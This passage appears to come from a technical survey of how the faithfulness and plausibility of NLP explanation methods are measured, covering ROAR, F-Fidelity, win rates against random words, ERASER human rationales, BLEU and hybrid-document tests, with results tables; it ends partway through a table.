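Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which uses retraining to adapt the model to inputs with missing parts. The tester ranks the parts of every training and test example by importance, removes the top 10 percent, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. They then repeat this for larger shares and for a random ranking. If a method finds the important parts, the retrained models' accuracy should fall faster than it does with random removal.

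Hooker and colleagues first tested the effect of retraining the model after deleting features. They used artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and removed the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the 12 useless features were gone.

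They then applied ROAR to three large image datasets, training five networks for each method and each share of pixels removed. Three popular methods, including plain gradients, did no better than random removal and often did worse, though all three had appeared to work without retraining. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which average many noisy estimates, did much better than random removal.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text, where repetition is a serious problem. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a model may use only "great", so an explanation method with high fidelity will highlight only that word. Once "great" is deleted, the retrained model can learn to use "liked", so its accuracy stays high and the explanation method seems to have failed. The paper's recursive version recomputes the explanations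 on the retrained model after each 10 percent of words is deleted, so "liked" is deleted next. On the artificial data from the original ROAR paper, recursive ROAR gave exactly the right curve and ordinary ROAR did not.

They also condensed each curve into one number. Plot accuracy against the share of hidden words, once for random removal and once for the method. The score is

(area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the accuracy with every word hidden).

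A score of 100 percent means that the first step destroyed everything the model could use, and zero means that the method did no better than chance. Madsen and colleagues tested four methods on eight datasets with two models: RoBERTa and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word. One method was integrated gradients, which averages the gradients at 50 points between a blank input and the real one and costs about 50 times as much computing time as a single gradient. Some of the scores, in percent, were:

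| Dataset | Attention, LSTM | Gradient, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated gradients, LSTM | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 29.8 | 3.1 | 25.4 | 32.5 | 35.1 |
| SST (review sentences) | 15.7 | 7.6 | 26.1 | 37.8 | 32.9 |
| SNLI (inference) | 36.5 | 18.7 | 50.7 | −13.9 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3 (artificial stories) | 77.7 | 73.0 | 34.0 | 25.9 | −27.9 |

No explanation method did best on every model and dataset. On SNLI, integrated gradients was the best method for RoBERTa but worse than random for the LSTM. Attention, which several earlier papers had dismissed as an explanation, was among the best methods for the LSTM on most datasets. A good result for a method on one model and task is therefore weak evidence about how it will do on another, and Madsen and colleagues advise people to rerun the test on their own model and task.

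One problem with retraining is that it produces a different model from the one whose predictions needed explaining. ROAR measures how well a method works for a type of model on a type of data, so a bank cannot use it to decide whether to believe the explanations from the system it uses. Retraining also takes a great deal of computing, because every method needs a new model at every step.

The explanations can also leak the correct label, because in these tests the method explains that label. If it marks "bad" as important in negative reviews, the tester hides "bad" there and leaves it visible in positive ones. A retrained model can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. In one of the RoBERTa experiments, accuracy rose slightly after 60 percent of the words had been hidden, which should be impossible if hiding words only removes information. Madsen and colleagues argue that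 such leaks can make a method look worse than it is but never better.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found another way that ROAR scores can improve undeservedly. They processed finished explanations of images with operations that used neither the model nor the data. Such processing cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved the score. They traced the effect to ROAR's bias towards blurry explanations, which mark broad patches instead of scattered pixels. The two winners in the original ROAR study tended to remove whole objects, so this bias may explain part of their lead. Song and colleagues tested only images, and a ranking of words has no direct equivalent of blur. Still, a better ROAR score does not by itself show that an explanation contains more information about the model.

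### Training the model to cope with missing words

If retraining changes the model, one solution is to prepare the model for the test before anyone uses it. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, did this for RoBERTa, which had already been trained to predict hidden words. When they trained it further for a classification task, they left half of each batch intact and hid a random share of the words in the other half, anywhere from none to all.

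On 16 datasets, this preparation did not lower accuracy on intact text, though training sometimes failed to converge on two sets of artificial stories. To check whether the models could handle text with hidden words, Madsen and colleagues first hid every word. A sensible model should then do about as well as always guessing the most common label. The prepared models did, while models with ordinary training did worse.

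They also used a statistical test that flags a damaged text as unfamiliar if the numbers it produces inside the network differ too much from those produced by validation texts. The test flagged many of the texts that had lost their highlighted words when the network had ordinary training, but very few when it had the new training. This is an advance on ROAR, whose users had assumed without checking that retraining made the damaged inputs familiar. However, passing the test does not prove that an input is familiar.

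The deletion test followed recursive ROAR without the retraining. On review sentences, the gradient scored 40 percent with a prepared model and 26 percent under recursive ROAR. On one of the artificial datasets, the scores were 96 and 58 percent respectively. Madsen and colleagues call this comparison imperfect because the models differ and ROAR can leak labels. Methods that hide words to produce their explanations did best. On review sentences, hiding one word at a time and recording the effect scored 171 percent, and searching for the most damaging order scored 187 percent. Scores can exceed 100 percent because these methods distinguish words that support the label from words that count against it. Removing only the supporting words pushes the model towards the opposite label, which lowers its accuracy below that of a model given no words. The search was likely to come first because it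 optimised the test score.

The drawback is that someone has to train the model this way from the start, so an auditor who receives a finished system cannot use the technique without altering that system. The technique also relies on a kind of model that fills in hidden words, and Madsen and colleagues leave it to later work to extend it to models that generate text.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) briefly fine-tunes a copy of the trained model on examples with up to a fixed share β of the input removed at random. Because this training doesn't use the explanations, it cannot leak the label as ROAR can, and the same copy can be used to test every explanation method.

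The deletions in the test then stay within what the copy has practised. Instead of removing all the highlighted words, F-Fidelity removes a random portion of them, repeats this with new random draws and records how far the share of correct predictions falls. For a text of T words with s highlighted, the portion is

α = min(α₀, βT/s),

where α₀ is the portion that the tester would like to remove. Suppose that a text has 100 words, 40 of them highlighted, and that α₀ is 0.5 and β is 0.1. The tester wanted to delete 20 of the highlighted words, but the copy has only practised with up to 10 missing, so α falls to 0.25 and 10 words go. A second score removes words from the unhighlighted part under the same limit, and there a good explanation should make little difference.

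To test whether F-Fidelity is reliable, Zheng and colleagues took an existing explanation method and added increasing amounts of random noise to its output. The less noisy versions should rank higher, so they knew the right order in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier scores on images, time series and text. The plain deletion test sometimes ranked completely random explanations above ones that matched the ground truth. The experiment assumes that the original method had found something real, because adding noise to a worthless explanation would not make it worse.

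In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) object that F-Fidelity measures how well an explanation fits a model that has been further trained to handle damaged text, whereas an auditor wants to know about the model that people are using. They also point out that the extra training takes hours for each dataset.

### Comparing every explanation with random words

Basu and Chakraborty leave the model unchanged and compare deleting the highlighted words with deleting random words that leave the text equally strange. Strange text may lower the probability whichever words are missing, so deleting the highlighted words should lower it more than deleting the random ones.

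They keep the highlighted words, alter the rest and calculate how much of the model's support for its label survives:

retention = (s(kept) − s(empty)) / (s(full) − s(empty)).

Here, s is the model's score for its predicted label, and "empty" is that score when the model receives no text. In their example, a model scores "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" 0.78 for positive and an empty text 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72. The retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), so these two words preserve 79 percent of the full text's gain over the empty text.

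They then draw 50 random sets of the same number of words from the same text and calculate the retention of each. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats. A p-value, the probability of doing at least this well by luck, comes from

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (50 + 1).

If the two adjectives beat 46 of the 50 sets, the win rate is 92 percent and p is 5/51, or about 0.10. Even a high win rate on a single text is therefore only modest evidence. The main results are averages over 500 texts per dataset. Basu and Chakraborty count a rate above 60 percent as good, 55 to 60 as weak, 50 to 55 as close to random and anything lower as worse than random.

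DeYoung and colleagues reported average scores for random rankings in ERASER, so the paper is not quite right to present random comparisons as something ERASER lacked. The paper's new contributions are making the comparison within each text and testing whether the difference could be due to chance.

Basu and Chakraborty either deleted the other words or replaced them with words from other texts in the dataset. Replacement, which they call retrieval infill, keeps the length of the text the same. A list of forbidden words is meant to keep out replacements that reveal the label.

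They tested seven models with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards: GPT-2, LFM2, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek. The English data were SST-2, IMDB, e-SNLI and AG News, a set of news items sorted by topic. The explanations came from attention weights and gradients, and the top 20 percent of words counted as highlighted. For attention, the win rates in percent were as follows, with deletion first and replacement second:

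| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
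| Mistral | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

Seven models, four datasets and two explanation methods give 56 English settings for the deletion test. The explanations did worse than random words in 18 of them, 4 using attention and 14 using gradients. In review sentences, gradients often gave the highest score to an opening word such as "a" and did not highlight the adjectives. But gradients also produced the best result, a win rate of 97.2 percent for Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI.

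Nine of these 18 win rates lie between 45 and 50 percent, and the error margins the paper prints for other settings are mostly four or five points either way, so several of the nine could easily be chance. A tie also counts as a loss, and in a short sentence a random set will sometimes contain exactly the highlighted words, so a method with no skill would score slightly below 50 percent. Only two of the 18 are below 40 percent, gradients for GPT-2 on e-SNLI (29.5) and for DeepSeek on AG News (39.1). It is safer to conclude that the explanations showed no sign of beating random words in about a third of the settings, and were clearly worse in a few.

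### When the way of altering the text decides the result

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the attention explanations look excellent with deletion, with a win rate of 86.4 percent, but worse than random with replacement, at 42.6 percent. In 5 of the 28 attention settings, switching between deletion and replacement moved the win rate across the 55 percent threshold. On the long IMDB reviews, four of the seven models had a higher win rate with replacement, probably because deleting 80 percent of a long review leaves a very odd text. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both figures and treating the gap between them as a measure of uncertainty.

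Agreement between the results of deleting words and replacing them, as with Qwen 2.5 on e-SNLI, is reassuring but not conclusive, because a text with replaced words, such as "gorgeous a seductive an", is as unlike normal English as one with deleted words, such as "gorgeous seductive". Replacement words can also introduce clues about the label, and the list of forbidden replacements for AG News did not include the topic words. A check of 490 texts found such clues in 3.7 percent of them, with no significant effect on the win rate.

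When Basu and Chakraborty altered the text in a third way, replacing the deleted words with a marker for unknown words, the win rate of attention for GPT-2 on SST-2 fell from 59.8 to 12.9 percent. Hase and colleagues had found a marker to be one of the least disruptive options, but they used BERT and RoBERTa, which are trained on texts with many such markers. GPT-2 is not, so the best way to remove a word depends on how the model was trained.

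The wording of the prompt also matters. When Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompts for GPT-2 on e-SNLI, the win rate of gradients ranged from 14.7 to 68.6 percent. With each prompt, GPT-2 got only about a third of these three-way questions right, as it would by guessing. A guess may have no decisive words for an explanation to find, so the GPT-2 results provide little evidence about how the methods work on a capable model.

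Basu and Chakraborty also tested six other languages, using reviews and other opinionated texts written in each. With attention and deletion, the best and worst models were:

| Language | Highest win rate | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| French | Llama 3.1, 80.8 | GPT-2, 15.8 |
| German | Qwen 2.5, 82.7 | Llama 3.1, 39.1 |
| Hindi | GPT-2 and DeepSeek, 65.4 | Llama 3.1, 44.6 |
| Chinese | Qwen 2.5, 60.6 | Llama 3.1, 49.1 |
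| Turkish | Qwen 2.5, 79.3 | GPT-2, 29.7 |
| Arabic | Mistral, 72.6 | Llama 3.2, 37.1 |

With replacement, the lowest rate was 12.0 percent, for DeepSeek in German. GPT-2 splits Hindi words into far more pieces than French words but did much better in Hindi, so spreading a word's importance over many pieces does not seem to explain the low rates. The datasets also differ in content. On the native texts, GPT-2 did far better in German than in French, but when Basu and Chakraborty translated the same English review sentences into both languages, its win rates were 37.6 percent in French and 34.1 percent in German. Basu and Chakraborty therefore do not rank the languages. The very low French figure for GPT-2 is also doubtful, because another table in the paper gives 49.0 percent for what appears to be the same setting.

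The gap between raw scores and win rates was widest when Basu and Chakraborty deleted steps from a model's written reasoning instead of words from its input. They compared the two kinds of score in 120 settings, counting a comprehensiveness above 0.5 or a win rate above 55 percent as a pass. The results differed in 53 settings, and in 49 of those the explanation passed on comprehensiveness but failed on win rate against random steps. For one Llama model sorting news by topic, comprehensiveness was 0.96 and the win rate only 36 percent. They chose the 0.5 threshold themselves rather than taking it from ERASER, but 0.96 would pass almost any threshold.

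They ran LIME only on BERT, alongside attention, gradients and integrated gradients. On SST-2, LIME preserved more of the model's support than the other three methods, with an average of 0.62. On IMDB it scored 0.18, compared with 0.52 for gradients. Of the 20 combinations of five datasets and four methods, only 3 had any texts on which the explanation was significantly better than random words. One of these was LIME on SST-2, where the explanation was significantly better on 11.4 percent of texts.

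The many zeros are weaker evidence against the explanations than they seem. Basu and Chakraborty used 100 random sets per text for BERT, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. They also applied a correction for testing many texts at once. If the correction covers all 500 texts of a dataset, at least 50 must reach that smallest value before any can count as significant, so an explanation could beat all 100 random sets on 49 texts and still be reported as having zero significant texts.

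## Comparing explanations with passages that people marked

Deletion tests require running the model many times on text with words removed. A test that needs less computation is to count how many of the words a method highlights fall within passages that people marked as the reason for the label. The ERASER collection supports both tests.

### Seven datasets and the people who marked them

DeYoung and colleagues assembled ERASER from existing datasets. In the table, length is the average number of tokens (words and punctuation marks) per text, and κ measures how closely annotators agreed.

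| Dataset | Question the model answers | Length | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not significantly change an outcome in a medical trial? | 4,761 | not measured |
| BoolQ | Yes or no, according to a Wikipedia text? | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Does the source text support or refute a claim? | 327 | 0.85 |
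| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question about the text correct? | 303 | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Which of five answers fits a common-sense question? | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 16 | 0.74 |

Most of the marks come from the original datasets, whose annotators had not always marked all the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid people to mark everything relevant in some of the texts. Two fluent English speakers marked 200 film reviews, taking about five minutes per review. Four medical professionals marked 125 trial reports, averaging 31 minutes per report. Workers on Mechanical Turk marked 199 Wikipedia texts for $1.50 per text, averaging 21 minutes on each. Their pay came to about $4 an hour, which DeYoung and colleagues say they did not intend.

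People who were asked to mark all the evidence marked 19 percent of the words in 50 film reviews, compared with about 7 percent in the original validation set of reviews. Highlighting real evidence can therefore lower a method's score against the original marks and raise it against the exhaustive ones.

In e-SNLI, the instructions for marking words depended on the label. If the second sentence followed from the first, annotators had to mark at least one word in the first. If the sentences contradicted each other, annotators had to mark at least one word in each. Otherwise, they could mark words only in the second.

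The agreement figure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of words on which two sets of marks agree and p_e is the share expected by luck. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. DeYoung and colleagues consider all six values high, but some need caution. For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, they compared each annotator with a majority that included that annotator, which raises the figure. The value for FEVER rests on only 24 texts.

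### Scoring the overlap

Take the negative review "The jokes fall flat and the ending makes no sense". Suppose that a person marks "fall flat" and "makes no sense", five words in all, and that an explanation method highlights "jokes fall flat" and "sense", four words in all. They share three words, so the token scores are:

precision = shared words / highlighted words = 3/4 = 0.75

recall = shared words / marked words = 3/5 = 0.60

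F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

ERASER also scores whole passages using intersection over union (IOU), the number of words that two passages share divided by the number of words in either. "Jokes fall flat" and "fall flat" share two words out of three, for an IOU of 0.67. "Sense" and "makes no sense" share one out of three, for 0.33. DeYoung and colleagues count a passage as a match if its IOU is above 0.5, so the first pair is a match despite the extra word, and the second gets no credit. One of the two highlighted passages and one of the two marked passages have a match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50.

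People don't get perfect scores on these measures either. Individual annotators had an average token F1 of 0.62 on BoolQ and 0.80 on film reviews and e-SNLI when compared with the majority's markings.

For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues lower the cut-off for highlighting step by step, plot precision against recall, and report the area under the curve. A larger area means the method ranks the words that people marked nearer the top.

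| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

Attention matched the passages that people marked most closely on five of the seven datasets, although LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six. DeYoung and colleagues take this as a sign that attention can give explanations that are plausible but have low fidelity.

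Attention's lead is less certain than it looks. On CoS-E, attention barely beats random scores. Its two largest leads, on Evidence Inference and BoolQ, may be artefacts, because one common way of calculating the area gives slightly more than 0.5 to a method that scores every word the same when few words are marked. Deleting attention's top words on these two datasets also had almost no effect on the model. Attention's lead is clearer on Movie Reviews and MultiRC.

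### Why agreement is not fidelity

Agreement with human marks measures plausibility, so an explanation can score badly because it accurately shows that the model relied on a poor reason. If a classifier labelled the example review negative only because of the word "jokes", an explanation that highlighted just that word would score zero on both precision and recall.

In a milder example from ERASER, a model first selects words from a review and then classifies it from those words alone, so nothing outside the selection can have affected the label. When DeYoung and colleagues trained this model without human marks, it scored 0.92 for its labels on film reviews, but its selections had a token F1 of only 0.32 and a passage F1 of 0.01. The selection may include words that the classifier ignored, but the low scores aren't evidence that it used words outside the selection.

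Developers can also raise agreement by training the model on the marks. On e-SNLI, this training raised the same model's token F1 from 0.38 to 0.69, while its score for predicting the labels rose only from 0.90 to 0.92.

The online catalogue of explanation scores at DFKI, a German research centre for AI, says such comparisons assume that an accurate model makes its predictions for the intended reason. It warns that models may learn spurious cues or find valid evidence that people did not mark. It also repeats a recommendation to score explanations only where the prediction is correct and confident. This removes cases in which the marked passages support a label the model did not choose, but it also leaves out the mistakes that people most want explained.

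### Testing the marks on models

If people mark the right words, a model should be able to predict correctly from those words alone. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* by treating the human marks as explanations and calculating their two deletion scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They used four ERASER datasets, along with the SST review sentences and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks. Their models ranged from logistic regression to RoBERTa.

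The words people marked often did poorly as explanations of the models' predictions. Deleting them lowered the probability that RoBERTa, the most accurate model, assigned to its predicted label by an average of 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the dataset. When RoBERTa was given only the marked words, the probability fell by an average of 0.23 on e-SNLI and 0.15 on MultiRC. On five of the six datasets, the marked words were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest.

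Sometimes the problem was that the annotator had marked too little text. For the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, the marked passage gave the date but not the title, and the model's probability fell by 0.995 when the model was given only that passage. In a comment with two insults, the annotator marked only one, so deleting it barely changed the model's output.

In other cases the problem was the model. In one e-SNLI pair, a man "sits" on a couch in the first sentence and is "laying down" in the second. The annotator marked "sits" and "laying", which is enough for a person to see the contradiction, but the model's probability fell sharply with only those two words as input. The deletion scores alone don't show whether the annotator or the model is the source of the problem.

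A model's default answer can also distort the scores. Annotators of the Wikipedia comments marked only attacks, so a harmless comment has few marks or none. Because the model predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, an empty rationale looks almost perfectly sufficient for such a comment. Carton and colleagues correct for this by taking the full text's gain over an empty text and measuring how much of it the marked words preserve. Apart from cut-offs at 0 and 1, this is the retention formula that Basu and Chakraborty used six years later.

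On MultiRC, RoBERTa became more accurate when given only the marked sentences, although the probability of the label it first predicted fell. Both can happen because sufficiency is based on that label, even when it is wrong. If the marked sentences lead the model to correct a mistake, the probability of the wrong label falls and the marks get a worse sufficiency score.

In *What to Learn, and How*, a follow-up with BERT, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) found that accuracy on MultiRC rose from 68 to 74 percent when the model answered from the marked sentences instead of the full text. Of the texts it got wrong this way, it had got 27 percent right when it saw them in full. The researchers also removed marked words or added irrelevant ones at random. The gain in accuracy disappeared only when about 40 percent of the marked words were missing, and adding the same number of irrelevant words did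 much less harm. Token F1 doesn't reflect this difference because it gives precision and recall equal weight.

When Carton, Kanoria and Tan trained BERT on marked words as well as full texts, its accuracy on the marked words of e-SNLI came close to 100 percent. They suspect that the marks revealed the label. Annotators could mark only the second sentence when the first neither entailed nor contradicted it, so the position of the marks alone gives a strong hint about the label.

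More recent models also differ in how they respond to the same marks. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, compared four models with 110 to 160 million weights on six datasets. Removing the unmarked words generally made BERT less confident, but it made ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, more confident overall. Marks that are sufficient for one model may therefore be insufficient for another, so a poor score for human marks can reflect the model as well as the annotators.

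### When people mark different words

Since a label can have several valid reasons, annotators often choose different words. For *On the Evaluation of the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Sentiment Analysis Explanations*, El Zini, Mansour and colleagues (2022) had ten data scientists mark words in 1,973 sentences from film reviews, with more than one person marking each sentence. Each sentence had an average of 3.1 words marked by at least one of its annotators, but 0.9 marked by all of them.

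In 934 sentences, there was no word that everyone marked. For 82 of these, such as "not even the hanson brothers can save it", the dataset has no marks at all, because a reader would need outside knowledge. Of the 1,891 sentences with marks, 45 percent had no word that everyone marked. If two people share no words, a method that reproduced one person's choice exactly would get an F1 of zero against the other's.

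One remedy that Danilevsky and colleagues describe is to report the average human score and the annotators' agreement, so that readers can compare the human score with the method's. Researchers still have to decide how to combine the marks. They can accept every word that anyone marked, which allows for different valid reasons but also includes careless marks. Accepting only the words that everyone marked removes the careless marks, but in the film reviews it often leaves no words at all.

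Another remedy is to compare larger units, such as phrases instead of words. In the example review, the method highlighted words in both "the jokes fall flat" and "the ending makes no sense", the two clauses the person had marked. With clauses as the unit, F1 would rise from 0.67 to 1. This is fairer when people differ only about where a passage begins and ends. But a method that highlighted only "jokes" and "ending" would also get a perfect score, so larger units can hide the difference between a sensible reason and an odd one.

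### Two studies that seem to disagree

In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) compared six explanation methods on three tasks: judging the sentiment of review sentences, recognising what a user wants from a voice assistant, and identifying the topic of newsgroup posts. One method computes each word's Shapley value, which is the word's average effect on the output over all possible orders of adding the words. This method and LIME did well on both fidelity and agreement with experts, and Lu and Ma concluded that developers could aim for both at once.

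Basu and Chakraborty found no link between an explanation's agreement with human marks and its win rate, which compares the explanation with random words. For each text in e-SNLI, they measured the overlap (IOU) between the words the explanation highlighted and those people marked, then correlated it with the win rate. Across three models and two explanation methods, the correlations ranged from −0.018 to 0.033.

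| | Lu and Ma | Basu and Chakraborty |
|---|---|---|
| What they compared | Averages of different methods | Individual texts within one method and model |
| Reference answer | Rankings by GPT-4 | Words marked by people |
| Explanation methods | LIME, Shapley values, two based on attention, two on gradients | Attention, gradient |
| Models | BERT, RoBERTa | GPT-2, DeepSeek, Mistral |
| Tasks | Sentiment, user requests, topics | Inference between sentences |
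| Fidelity score | Change in probability | Win rate against random words |

The first row matters most. One method might average 80 percent on fidelity and 60 percent on agreement with the marked passages, while another averages 50 and 30. The method with higher fidelity also has higher agreement, but within each method, the explanations that best match the marks may be no more faithful to the model than the rest. The two findings can therefore both be correct.

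The 2024 study's evidence of agreement is also weaker than its conclusion suggests. The "expert" was the language model GPT-4, which ranked the words given the text and its label. Lu and Ma checked its rankings against those of one researcher and found rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.86. The explanation methods' full rankings correlated only weakly with GPT-4's. For LIME and Shapley values, the top four words overlapped with GPT-4's by more than 60 percent on the sentiment and voice-assistant tasks. But those texts averaged seven to nine words, and at that length four words chosen at random would overlap with GPT-4's top four by about half.

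GPT-4's rankings did surprisingly well on fidelity. On the newsgroup posts, their comprehensiveness for RoBERTa was 0.575, about the same as LIME's 0.572 and well above the best attention or gradient method's 0.232. GPT-4 had no access to RoBERTa's workings, so it must have picked words that both models treated as signs of the topic. This approach would not work for a classifier that relied on a cue GPT-4 did not expect.

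The 2026 result has limits too. With 351 to 493 texts per correlation, Basu and Chakraborty estimate that they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.14 or more. The sentences are short, so the top 20 percent is only a few words, and chance differences in those words can hide a real link. GPT-2 also performed close to chance on this task. But DeepSeek and Mistral showed no link either, and Basu and Chakraborty conclude that researchers should test the two qualities separately.

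Other comparisons of averages do not support a general link between fidelity and agreement with human marks. El Zini and colleagues fed eight sentiment models only the words that each explanation method had chosen. The models labelled between 88 and 94 percent of the sentences correctly with LIME's words, but between 55 and 82 percent with words from anchors, a method that looks for a few words sufficient to fix the prediction. Yet anchors agreed best with the human marks. Similarly, in ERASER, LIME usually scored highest on comprehensiveness, while attention usually scored highest on agreement. A method can do well on both, as Lu and Ma found, but developers cannot tell from a good agreement score which method has higher fidelity.

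### Prose explanations and word overlap

Prose explanations have no highlighted words to count, so researchers often compare them with explanations that people wrote. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues collected such explanations for *e-SNLI* (2018) from 6,325 workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers wrote one explanation for each sentence pair in the training set and three for each pair in the validation and test sets. Many explanations followed stock phrases, so the researchers had 11 percent of all explanations rewritten.

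The usual score is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. It counts how many of the candidate's single words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference. With p₁ to p₄ as these four shares, the formula is

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where b is a penalty for candidates shorter than the reference.

Suppose the human reference for the man who sits on a couch in one sentence and is lying down in the other is "A man cannot sit and lie down at the same time". A model might give the valid reason "Someone who is seated is not lying flat", which scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference. Another model might write the false sentence "A man can sit and lie down at the same time". Its four shares are 10/11, 8/10, 6/9 and 5/8, and it has the same length as the reference, so it scores 0.74.

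BLEU shows the same weakness on real data. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), the creators of e-SNLI used BLEU to score the third human explanation of each pair against the other two, and the score was similar to that of mediocre machine explanations. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), concludes that BLEU is unsuitable for judging explanations. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022), human judges approved of a noticeable share of the explanations with low BLEU scores.

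Scores that compare meanings agree somewhat better with human ratings. BERTScore, for example, uses a language model's numerical representations to match words with similar meanings. *e-ViL* (2021) compared automatic scores with human ratings of 3,566 explanations for tasks that combine images and text. BERTScore was one of the two best scores, and the highest correlation was 0.293. On one dataset, where the explanations were more complex or speculative, BLEU had no significant correlation with the ratings. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) cites another comparison in which BLEURT, a score trained to imitate human judgements, matched people's ratings clearly better than BLEU.

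The human explanations used as references contain mistakes. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets, reports an error rate of 9.6 percent for those in e-SNLI, and 19.6 percent for pairs where one sentence follows from the other. *WT5?!* (2020) points out that many of the prose explanations in CoS-E are nonsensical. For the question "What do you fill with ink to print?", the reference explanation of the answer "printer" is "health complications", so a model that explained the answer sensibly would score badly.

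Because of these problems, researchers who use e-SNLI often draw 50 to 100 explanations at random and compare them with the references by hand. A careful reader can recognise a valid reason that is worded differently, but is still comparing the model's explanation with a human's. A model that picks its labels using a spurious cue can learn to write the explanations people expect, and would then do well in this comparison too.

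## Planting a known cue and checking whether the explanation finds it

Researchers can avoid depending on human explanations by choosing the cue themselves. They set up the data or the model so that they know which part of the text the model has to use, then check whether the explanation points to that part. Unlike LIME's 2016 recall test, this method works on neural networks that people cannot interpret directly.

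### Documents stitched together from different sources

*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives an example of what human annotation misses. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in a collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of them in the electronics group. A network trained on these posts probably learns to associate the name with electronics. One explanation method highlighted the name, but the human annotator had not marked it.

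Poerner and colleagues' alternative needs no annotators. They split the test texts into sentences, shuffled them and joined them ten at a time into "hybrid documents", which a trained network then classified. If the network labels a hybrid as electronics, the evidence should lie in the sentences from electronics posts. An explanation method scores a hit when the word it ranks highest comes from a text with the predicted label, and its pointing score is the share of hybrids with a hit. They discarded hybrids in which no sentence came from a text with the predicted label, which removed 14 to 20 percent of the newsgroup hybrids and almost none of those made from Yelp reviews, which had only two labels, positive and negative.

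Another test is whether an explanation method can identify a verb's subject when other words separate the two. The network reads the part of a Wikipedia sentence before the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above encourages", the subject is "link", so a method scores a hit only if it ranks "link" highest, not "editor". The networks predicted about 1.4 million verbs correctly and about 20,000 incorrectly, and the main score uses the correct predictions.

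The methods included several kinds of gradient, along with occlusion, which blanks out words and records how the output changes. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and passes a quantity called relevance back through the network. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

R(i) = Σ R(j) · aᵢwᵢⱼ / a′ⱼ,

where aᵢwᵢⱼ is what unit i sent to unit j, and a′ⱼ is the total that j received. If j has a relevance of 1 and received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, they get 0.75 and 0.25. DeepLIFT works in a similar way but explains the difference between the output for the text and the output for a blank input.

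Poerner and colleagues tested a variant of LIME, called LIMSSE, instead of LIME itself. They designed it because they thought LIME's random deletions were unsuitable for networks that depend on word order. LIMSSE takes 3,000 random snippets of one to six consecutive words, runs the network on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The table gives the range of pointing scores, in percent, across five networks for the hybrids and four for the verbs.

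| Method | Yelp hybrids | Newsgroup hybrids | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE, fitted to the network's raw score | 91–94 | 83–89 | 62–67 |
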